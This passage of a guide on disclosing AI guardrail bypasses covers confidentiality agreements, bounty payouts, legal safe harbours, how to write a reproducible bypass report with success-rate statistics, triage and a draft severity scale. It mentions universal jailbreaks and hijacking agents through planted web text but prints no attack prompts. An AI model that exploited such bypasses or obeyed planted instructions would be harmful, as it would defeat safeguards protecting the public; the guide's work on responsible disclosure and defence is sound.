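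These are reasons to keep prompts, outputs and questions secret, perhaps for years, but they don't explain why a researcher shouldn't be able to say, long after the fix, that a certain model had a universal bypass in a certain month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that agreements this broad do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Under the current terms, a participant who knows otherwise can't contradict such a claim without permission.

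Other vendors and governments may also stay uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other services, but the promise is in a disclosure policy that excludes model testing, so a participant would be unwise to rely on it. A government that wants to know how often guardrails fail has to depend on what vendors choose to share.

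Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when the company may not even pay for the work (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). Her objection applies most strongly to people who get nothing for their work, and less to those who sign in return for test access and permission to attack. But a company can offer both without demanding permanent silence, and Anthropic's cyber programme requires no such agreement.

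The companies also follow shorter timetables for conventional flaws. In an older copy of its security bounty terms, OpenAI asks finders to keep details confidential until it authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Its reason is that a second AI model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Other people can rediscover a bypass too, so secrecy may protect the public for less time than the agreements allow for. Publishing a full biological bypass after 30 days would still be reckless, because repairs to a trained model are so uncertain.

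Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the vendor had fixed the bypass or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell government institutions and any other vendor whose models had the same weakness. This seems much better for the public, and it would do vendors little harm beyond embarrassment. Deciding what counts as "high level" is difficult, since even a general description might help a skilled attacker. Letting the vendor comment on a draft, as CERT/CC asks finders to do in ordinary disclosure, would remove much of that risk.

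A programme can also vet its testers without silencing them. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that open programmes bring more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The Centre suggests a hybrid in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. Parsons, whose company Intigriti sells such programmes, adds that many researchers learn their skills in public ones. If he is right, a field with only private bounties will find it harder to replace the experts it depends on.

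### What a bypass is worth

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, but the increase almost certainly doesn't cover guardrail bypasses. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes the programme as covering vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software. Other reports also give conventional flaws as examples. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* cites a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the illustrative reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

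The headline figure of $172,000 is also an illustration, not a payment anyone has received. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* shows how OpenAI calculates it, using the example of a flaw that exposes users' messages. The base reward of $100,000 rises by 30% because the feature is new, then by 15% because the report is good. A loyalty bonus brings the total to $171,925, which implies a further 15%.

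The older copy of OpenAI's security bounty terms excludes jailbreaks unless they have an additional security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. The Safety Bug Bounty, which also excludes most jailbreaks, pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site Digit. The private biological programme is therefore the main way to earn money from an OpenAI bypass, and its $50,000 prize is slightly less than the example reward for the one-click account takeover.

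It is hard to say whether that is too little. Parsons notes that nobody has yet benchmarked supply and demand for these skills, and that researchers also care about recognition and prompt, honest communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic once argued for paying well because a malicious researcher with no legitimate buyer may sell a bypass on a black market. A bounty can compete with the black market only if it covers the bypass. Someone with a universal bypass for chemical weapons may be unable to sell it to either programme, since both now concentrate on biology.

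### Testing without permission

Outside a bounty program, the researcher's first problem is the contract with the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, even if the researcher means to report the results. The vendor can respond by closing the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In a talk hosted by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that people had lost access at many companies, and that some researchers might also fear for their chances of being hired there. A ban also stops the person who knows the bypass best from checking whether the fix works.

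Computer-misuse law is a less likely source of trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. The Supreme Court read the second part narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so someone who only sends forbidden prompts from an ordinary account is an unlikely defendant. But the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of authorisation, and anyone who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Act, according to CyberScoop. This policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing.

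Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It found that the obstacles they described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore have done little to prevent account bans.

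### What a safe harbour covers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for that research. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not decide at its "sole discretion" who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise, researchers can't rely on the promise, since the company can decide afterwards that it never applied.

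| Risk | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sues | Protects good-faith testers | No protection |
| The vendor closes the account | No protection | Protects good-faith testers |
| A prosecutor brings charges | Doesn't bind the prosecutor, though the vendor's permission helps the defence | No protection |
| Another company sues | No protection | No protection |
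| The output is illegal to possess | No protection | No protection |

The technical promise is hard to keep because an attacker the vendor catches can also claim to be a researcher. One solution is for testers to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic's biological bounty, for example, requires participants to create their accounts with a HackerOne email address.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Anthropic's disclosure policy from the same month is one example. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and Anthropic keeps the "sole determination" of good faith. Anthropic welcomes bypass reports by email but does not clearly extend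 the promise to the people who send them. It invites researchers to email disclosure@anthropic.com to ask whether planned research fits its rules.

OpenAI's written position is better. In the older copy of its security bounty terms, OpenAI does not accept bypasses through the bounty or pay for them, but it extends its safe harbour to research on "model issues" that follows the policy. The reward amounts in that copy are out of date, so anyone relying on the safe harbour should confirm that it is still in the current terms. They should also read its conditions, which include using only their own accounts and keeping findings confidential until OpenAI authorises their release.

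In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard wording for such promises, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It adds to the safe harbour for traditional software research that the company introduced in 2022. This is useful because older wording often covers only security. IBM (2025), for instance, protects good-faith investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability", and it is debatable whether a bypass counts as either. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne wants to extend similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended outputs.

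HackerOne's safe harbour wording protects researchers only if a company adopts it. In May 2026, Anthropic was closing its disclosure programme on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026), and the programme's record there showed the 2022 safe harbour as active but had no entry for the AI safe harbour. Because the programme was closing, the missing entry is weak evidence about Anthropic's present policy, but it is a reason to check the programme's page before assuming protection.

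Legislation has moved slowly and has mostly protected conventional security research. In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law so that people who look for vulnerabilities in information systems don't commit a crime if they meet strict conditions. It is doubtful whether persuading a model to answer a prohibited question counts as finding a vulnerability under that law. Until a court or legislature settles such questions, written permission from the vendor protects researchers better than a general argument about good faith.

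### When the evidence is itself illegal

Sexual images of children are the clearest case in which good intentions don't help. Under US federal law, the prosecution must prove that the person possessed the material knowingly, so possession is not a strict-liability offence, though people sometimes call it one. But the law has no general exception for research, and someone who deliberately tests whether a model will produce such images can hardly claim not to know what they are. Synthetic images can also be illegal, and the rules for them and for written material differ between countries.

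US law gives a narrow defence to a person who has fewer than three images of child sexual abuse and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who attaches such an image to a vendor's reporting form could therefore lose the defence. These conditions also conflict with the normal practice of saving every output as evidence.

Independent researchers should not test for child sexual abuse material. If a model produces it unexpectedly, the safest course is to stop, make no copies or screenshots, and get legal advice at once. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children takes reports in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation takes them in Britain. The researcher can still tell the vendor when the output appeared and on which account, without sending the output itself, so that the vendor's staff can find it.

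In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, legally test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. That approach seems right, because somebody has to check these guardrails, but it would not protect independent researchers who lack authorisation.

### Whether liability makes vendors silent

Legal risk may also affect the people who receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that vendors stay silent to avoid creating a record that could help someone sue them, but they have only indirect evidence. OpenAI's temporary support for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, shows that the company wanted less liability, but not that any vendor ignored a report for that reason. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, so developers evidently disagree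 about liability.

Fear of liability is also a weak explanation for ignoring a report. An emailed report creates a record whether or not the vendor replies, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it. Fear of liability would better explain why a vendor offers no reporting channel or avoids writing down how serious a bypass is. Concern for reputation could have the same effects, since a vendor that acknowledges a universal bypass can no longer claim that its model withstood every test. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could help separate these motives, as could comparing how often vendors answered reports before and after a change in liability law.

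## Writing a report that can be reproduced

A vendor may close a report because its staff can't reproduce the bypass. Sometimes the finder made a mistake, but the staff may also have tested a slightly different system or stopped after too few attempts. A useful report gives them the details they need to recreate the finder's conditions, along with the bypass's expected success rate.

Under its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic does not pay for a report without enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If several people report the same flaw, it pays only for the first report it received, and only if it can fully reproduce the flaw from that report. It may also close reports written by AI if they are theoretical or mistaken, and it expects finders to check every claim themselves. These rules cover flaws in infrastructure and code. Anthropic does not list what an emailed report of a bypass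 must contain.

### What the forms cover

Reporting forms are an inconsistent guide to what a report should contain. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS). The MITRE form has more than seven times as many fields as OpenAI's, but by their count it covers less than twice as many kinds of information (19 versus 11). FLARE-AI, the form they built to send one report to several recipients, covers 22 kinds in 17 to 30 fields.

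In FLARE-AI, most of the fields a recipient needs to reproduce a bypass are optional, including reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistics. That keeps the form short for ordinary users, but someone reporting a bypass should treat these fields as required.

Even the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print leaves it unclear which model to test. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but it describes an attack that recovered part of a model's internal weights and gives results only for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An analyst would have to write back to find out which model was meant.

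Reporting checklists from conventional security are a good starting point. In its 2025 disclosure policy, Anthropic asks for a summary, the type and severity of the flaw, technical details, its location, steps to reproduce it, proof such as scripts or screenshots, the likely impact and any suggested remedy. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which governs the reports OpenAI sends to other companies about their software, adds the affected versions and, where feasible, a ready-made copy of the software environment in which the flaw appears. Nobody outside the vendor can package a hosted model like that, so the finder has to describe the environment instead. Neither list includes the number of attempts, which matters much more when a flaw works only some of the time.

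### Which system answered

A report should name the model, its version and the access channel. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the user's location. The channel matters because the same model may have different guardrails in a chat app, in the API (the interface through which other software uses the model) and in another company's product. Location matters because local law affects what the developer must do. For example, some developers wanted the reporter's country because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

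API users can usually copy the exact model identifier from their code. App users may see only a product name. For them, the best substitute for a version number is the date, time and time zone of each attempt, because the developer should know what it was running then.

A session or request identifier is better still, because the vendor can use it to find its own record of the conversation. Developers wanted FLARE-AI to generate links to sessions automatically, so that reporters wouldn't have to enter identifiers by hand. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty have to attach their HackerOne username to every request, which helps the company find their tests. A finder outside any programme can help the vendor search by running all the tests from one account and listing the identifiers. The report still has to make sense without the identifiers, since the vendor may already have deleted its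 records.

The report also has to identify the model that replied. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A finder whose script saves only the text of each answer could miss the notice and report an ordinary Opus 4.8 answer as a bypass of Fable 5.

### The conversation and its settings

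The vendor needs the whole conversation in order, as text, with any uploaded files. The final message may fail to bypass the guardrails without the messages before it, and a screenshot loses formatting details that the model received. Security researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for a description field beside each uploaded file, since a folder of unlabelled attachments is hard to use. If the finder wrote a system prompt, the report should include it. If another company wrote it and the finder can't see it, the report should say so.

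The finder should also record every setting that could affect the answer. An important one is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Others include the reasoning mode, any limit on answer length, and tools such as web search. A search tool may return different pages the next day, so the report should include what it returned at the time. In an app, the finder's saved instructions and the app's memory of earlier chats are also settings, though they are easy to forget.

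Academic researchers suggested that reporters describe the behaviour they expected alongside the behaviour they saw. For a bypass, that means naming the rule the model broke and showing that the model normally follows it. The researchers doubted that reporters could identify a flaw's cause, such as training data, without seeing inside the system. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer for the cause, and a confident guess may mislead the vendor's staff.

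Rewordings of one technique belong in a single report, with successes counted separately for each. Researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood a reporting system. A different technique should have its own report, even if it produces the same prohibited answer.

Finally, the report should list the other models the finder tried, including those on which the technique failed, and everyone else who has received the report. It should also state whether the technique is public and whether the finder plans to publish. Recipients called this information critical for setting priorities, yet Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC and Google's reward programme collect it on their forms. On any other form, the first line of the description is a good place for it.

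### Why the same input fails for the recipient

Chance is the simplest explanation when a reported bypass can't be reproduced. A language model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by putting 876 plain harmful requests to four open models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). A judging model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty runs.

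With the temperature set to zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, between 5% and 12% of requests still changed label from run to run, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. Larsen attributes the remaining variation partly to small differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and partly to inconsistent judging. These results are good evidence that a single attempt can mislead, but they don't predict how a bypass will behave on a commercial system with separate classifiers, because the models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and the requests contained no bypass.

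The system may also have changed even if the model and its name stayed the same, because a vendor can update a classifier separately. Anthropic warns that its classifiers for Fable 5 might change in response to feedback or experience. In June 2026 it trained a new classifier that it says blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who tried that technique ten times in July would probably have been blocked every time, even though the original report was accurate.

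The finder and the analyst may get different results even if they test at the same moment. Customers with verified identities may have looser guardrails, a vendor may be trying out a new classifier on some of its users, and an employee's account may not behave like a customer's. Anthropic avoids part of this problem in its biological bounty by giving participants a test version that matches the public one. The test version presumably changes when the public one does, so participants still need to record dates.

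A finder can catch some of these problems before sending the report. At OpenAI, a security engineer who did not find the flaw reviews each outgoing report for accuracy and reproducibility. An independent researcher could ask one trusted colleague to follow the written steps from a different account. This tests the instructions and shows whether the bypass depends on the first account's settings. But one more person then knows about an unfixed bypass, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid sharing it.

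### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a bypass works in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 60%, but ten attempts say little about the underlying rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show that uncertainty. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

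The Wilson interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 31% to 83%, and for 60 in 100 it runs from about 50% to 69%. It also gives a sensible range when no attempt succeeds. Zero successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a rate of up to about 28%, but the simpler formula that many people learn first would put the rate at exactly zero.

The recipient has to decide when to stop trying to reproduce the bypass. If it works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*.

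| True reproduction rate | No success in 10 attempts | No success in 30 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost never | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 149 |

An analyst who tries a bypass that works 10% of the time will fail to reproduce it in ten attempts about a third of the time. With thirty attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. If the finder reports the success rate, the analyst can choose a sensible number of attempts before starting, which takes far less effort than arguing about a closed report.

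The same arithmetic helps to tell bad luck from a changed system. If the finder succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the vendor succeeds in 3 of 10, chance could easily explain the difference. If the vendor fails all 10, chance is a poor explanation, because even at a 31% success rate, the bottom of the finder's interval, ten failures in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. The vendor should then compare versions, classifiers and account settings before deciding that the finder was wrong.

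These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, so each should start in a new conversation, with memory turned off if possible. They also assume that the finder didn't choose which attempts to count. People usually find a bypass by trying many wordings, and the one that did best was probably helped by luck. It is better to fix the wording and the number of attempts first, then run them all afresh and report every result. If the attempts cover several prohibited questions, the report should give a count for each, because a technique that always works on one question and never on another can have the same average as one that works half the time on both.

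The finder also needs a comparison without the bypass, because some models occasionally answer a plain prohibited request. In Larsen's most detailed set of results, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of responses and partly in another 10.9%. If the plain request works as often as the supposed bypass, the technique adds nothing, though the vendor may still want to know that its guardrail is weak.

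The success rate can also depend on how the finder judged the responses. Two judging models in Larsen's study gave the same label 89.1% of the time, but most responses were easy refusals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. For Llama, the share of requests that changed label was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. A report should therefore define success in a sentence, count partial answers separately and name the judge, whether human or machine. If there are only a few dozen answers, a person can read them all.

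### OpenAI's rule that an attack must work half the time

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty applies its 50% threshold to hijackings of other people's AI agents, not to content jailbreaks, which the programme excludes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* also lists conditions for the whole programme, including that issues be consistently reproducible and that researchers use only their own test accounts as victims.

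OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of attempts, which greatly affects how often the result is wrong. With 10 attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will wrongly pass, with at least 5 successes, about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will wrongly fail about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, either mistake happens only about 2% or 3% of the time. A finder with 6 successes in 10 has technically met the threshold, but would be wise to run more attempts before submitting. Even with 60 successes in 100, the lower end of the confidence interval is only just above half.

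A threshold spares staff from chasing reports they can't confirm and gives finders a clear target, but it is a crude measure of danger. An attacker who plants text on a popular website may reach thousands of agents, and at a success rate of 10% would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 that read it. A 50% threshold would make even less sense for content bypasses, because a person who wants the prohibited answer can ask again. Bypasses with low success rates are still worth reporting, and they need more careful documentation.

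### Showing harm without spreading it

The vendor needs the full input to reproduce a bypass, but it seldom needs the full dangerous output, because it can generate that from the input. The finder can therefore redact the output, keeping its length, headings and general subject, and replacing quantities, names and specific steps with notes of what is missing. If the bypass works too rarely for the vendor to regenerate the output, the vendor should be able to use the session identifier to find the original.

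The safest report has two parts. The first is a summary that staff can forward freely, with the affected system, the reproduction rate and the type of harm, but no bypass text. The second contains the full input and any sensitive evidence, which only the people reproducing the bypass need. Child-safety organisations gave Longpre and colleagues similar advice about child abuse material, recommending that detailed evidence go only to the proper authorities and that a sanitised report go through FLARE-AI.

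The finder can send the summary first and ask how the vendor wants to receive the rest. A private reporting platform or an encrypted file is better than ordinary email, which people may forward or leave in several inboxes. For its 2025 bio bug bounty, OpenAI brought accepted testers onto a dedicated platform. If the finder sends a link to a shared conversation, anyone who obtains the link may be able to open it.

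Agreed test questions reduce how much dangerous material a finder has to produce. With a fixed set like the one in Anthropic's biological bounty, the vendor can prepare good answers in advance, and different finders' results are easier to compare. Someone outside a programme has no such list and should choose the mildest request that the guardrail reliably blocks. This follows a principle in Anthropic's policy on conventional flaws, under which researchers should not exploit a flaw further than they must to prove it exists.

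A bypass that works on mild requests, the kind a classifier blocks only as a safety margin, may fail on dangerous ones. The finder can describe the result accurately and invite the vendor to test more serious requests, which the vendor's staff can do without breaking the company's terms.

A model that stops refusing may still give instructions that are wrong, incomplete or invented, and a finder without training in the subject may not notice. Such an answer still shows that the guardrail failed, but it is weaker evidence of danger. In its draft scale for cyber bypasses, Anthropic gives less weight to a technique if an expert has to pick out its few effective outputs from many useless ones. Only a suitable expert can judge whether the instructions are correct, and for weapons the vendor or a government body should find that expert. Nobody should test the instructions in practice or post them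 online to ask whether they are right. If the finder has not had them checked, the report can say "The model complied; accuracy not checked".

It also helps to know whether the answer was available elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated the June 2026 report on Fable 5, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. An independent finder can make a smaller comparison if the request is mild, perhaps with one older model and a web search. The result affects the severity grade the vendor will later assign, but not whether the bypass is real.

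### A specimen report

The developer, model and rule in the sample report below are invented. Example Labs runs a puzzle assistant on its model Finch 2. The assistant may give hints for a newspaper's prize crossword but must not reveal complete answers before the competition closes. The sample omits the bypass text, which a real reporter would send separately.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A reworded request makes Finch 2 reveal complete answers to an open prize crossword. |
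| Public status | Not public, as far as the reporter knows. No other recipient has this report. The reporter would like to publish after a fix and will agree a date with Example Labs. |
| Model and version | Finch 2, identifier finch-2-0814, as shown in the API. |
| Access route | Example Labs' API. A smaller test used the web app, which shows no version number. |
| Location and account | United Kingdom; standard paid account; no special access. |
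| Date and time | 21 September 2026, 14:05 to 15:40 UTC. The attached list has a time and request identifier for every attempt. |
| Settings | API: temperature 1.0, standard reasoning mode. App: default settings, memory off, no saved instructions. |
| System prompt | API: Example Labs' published puzzle prompt, unchanged. App: not visible to the reporter. |
| Tools | None in the API. Web search off in the app. |
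| Conversation | One user message, no files. The full text is in an encrypted attachment; the reporter will send the password through the channel Example Labs chooses. |
| Expected behaviour | Hints only until the competition closes on 27 September. |
| Observed behaviour | Complete answers, usually with an explanation of the clue. |
| Attempts and successes | API: 31 complete answers in 50 attempts (62%; 95% Wilson interval 48% to 74%), plus 6 partial answers and 13 refusals. Five clues, ten attempts each; complete answers by clue: 8, 7, 6, 6 and 4. App: 3 complete answers in 20 attempts (15%; interval 5% to 36%). |
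| Comparison without the bypass | API, same five clues asked plainly: no complete answers in 50 attempts (interval 0% to 7%). |
| Test procedure | The reporter fixed the wording and the number of attempts beforehand, and started a new conversation each time. |
| How success was judged | Complete: every letter of an answer. Partial: at least half the letters. Two people labelled the API answers separately and disagreed on 2 of 50, which they settled by discussion. |
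| Correctness | Not yet known. The reporter will compare the answers with the newspaper's solution after 27 September. |
| Evidence of harm | Four sample outputs, with the answers removed because the competition is still open. Likely harm: unfair entries in a small prize draw. |
| Other models | Finch 1, same message: no complete answers in 20 attempts. Other developers' models: not tested. |
| Cause and remedy | Cause unknown. Possible remedy: check each output against the current crossword's answers before showing it. |
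| Contact | The reporter's email address, and a willingness to retest after a fix. |

The gap between a 62% success rate in the API and 15% in the app may come from the system prompt, a classifier or the app's temperature setting, and the reporter can't tell which. If 15% is the true rate, an analyst who read only the summary and tried the app ten times would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing the bypass fail every time. With the full report, the analyst would start with the API and probably see the bypass work within the first few attempts.

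## Triage and severity grading

When a report like the one on Finch 2 arrives, the developer has to confirm that the bypass works, judge how much harm it could do and assign someone to fix it. Security teams call this triage. It is a settled routine for software flaws, and the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains it for organisations that have never received a report. Most of the routine also works for bypasses, but grading severity is the harder part because it depends on who gets the model's answer and what they could already get elsewhere.

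### From the inbox to a named owner

The NCSC advises organisations to thank the finder promptly and give each report a unique reference number. Under its model policy, organisations promise to reply within five working days and aim to triage the report within ten. Two weeks is too long if a universal bypass is already on social media. Whoever opens a report should immediately check for signs that the bypass is public, in use or related to weapons, and move any such report to the front of the queue before anyone tests it.

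The analyst next checks whether the report is in scope and whether someone has sent it before. Duplicates are hard to recognise because there is no faulty line of code to compare. Linking suspected duplicates is safer than closing the later report, since the developer can test afterwards whether a single fix blocks both.

The analyst tries to reproduce the bypass by repeating the finder's steps as many times as the reported success rate requires. If that fails, the NCSC advises asking the finder for more information. Its scheme has two open states, new and triaged, and four reasons for closing a report: the report is invalid or out of scope, it is a duplicate, it is useful but doesn't warrant a fix, or the organisation has fixed the flaw. None of these fits a bypass that the analyst couldn't reproduce but has no reason to disbelieve. A developer needs another open state for such reports,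 with a record of the attempts and the version tested.

Once the bypass works, the analyst tests how far it extends by changing one thing at a time: the wording, the prohibited request, the model or product, or the length of the task. For Finch 2, that might mean trying new clues, another newspaper's crossword, and a longer conversation. This search can be short, because grading a bypass takes far fewer variants than repairing the guardrail.

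An expert in the subject then judges whether the answer is correct and complete, and how much skill a reader would still need to use it. The expert can also compare it with what people can get without the bypass, from weaker models and from a similar amount of time with public tools and sources. Ideally the expert doesn't know which answer came from the bypass, because text that a guardrail was supposed to block may look more dangerous than the same text from a search engine. If a public crossword solver gives the same answers as Finch 2, the bypass still breaks Example Labs' rule, but fixing it is not urgent.

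The developer can now grade the bypass and assign it to a named person. The choice of person depends on which layer failed, since different teams may look after refusal training, the classifiers and the account checks. The NCSC suggests updating the finder once triage is complete, and says organisations need not commit to a timescale. A finder who is waiting to publish also needs the grade, the reasons for it, and at least the date of the next update.

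### What triage costs

The NCSC also addressed bypasses specifically in *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post written jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies welcomed disclosure and bounty programmes for bypasses but warned that triaging and managing the reports could take a lot of work. They added that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

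Their three principles for running a programme would all reduce that work. With a clear scope, finders know what counts as success, and fewer of them send reports the developer will reject. If the developer runs an internal review before launch and fixes what it finds, analysts don't have to confirm weaknesses the developer could have found itself. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

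Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies drew partly on AISI's experience helping to judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents. The agencies advise developers to have mature security management and disclosure practices before inviting reports, because otherwise they may mishandle the bypasses reported to them. This is sound advice about when to launch a bounty, but it is a weak reason to have no reporting channel at all, because finders will discover bypasses whether or not the developer is ready. An unprepared developer is still better off receiving a report than learning of the bypass from an attack.

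Expert time is probably the scarcest resource, since software can easily repeat a prompt but few people can judge an exploit or a laboratory protocol. Suppose a developer receives 200 reports in a month and an expert needs two hours for each. Reviewing them all would take 400 hours, or the full working month of two or three people. If the checks for scope, duplicates and reproducibility remove 150 reports, the experts need 100 hours. That is a good reason to do these checks first, except when a report describes something so dangerous that an expert should see it at once.

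### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after disagreeing with the US government over how serious one bypass was, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading bypasses that help with cyberattacks. Quartz reported that Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other industry partners in its Glasswing programme. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

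The grader scores the bypass on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader estimates | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful bypass takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have | No gain over public tools (0) | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
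| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | A lot of skilled work by the user | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

Two of these axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in attacking computers, and is higher if the output helps people who already have that expertise. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A bypass that takes great skill to use but produces an excellent exploit scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

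The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which the developer may raise but not lower.

Anthropic lists three reasons for raising a level, and allows others:

- One output is serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
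- The developer has no fix it can apply soon, because the bypass exploits a basic capability of the model.
- The bypass can be combined with other unfixed findings to make the risk materially worse.

Anthropic's written text doesn't give the sums at which one severity level ends and the next begins, and its scoring tables are images, so readers can't convert a score to a level from the text alone. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of what the tables contain, including that the highest sums are Critical. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. One of its CJS-0 examples is a harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials.

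Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If every point tripled the risk, a bypass scoring four points higher than another would be 3⁴, or 81, times as serious. Treating risk as a product also explains why the scale needs its stopping rule. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, whatever the other factors are, but if the scores were simply added, its points on the other three axes would still count.

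An embargo lowers the grade, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on discoverability. If the technique leaks, that score immediately rises to its maximum, and the grade may rise too, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer planning a fix should probably grade the bypass twice, once as reported and once as if it were public, and base its timetable on the higher grade.

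### Log4Shell at different dates

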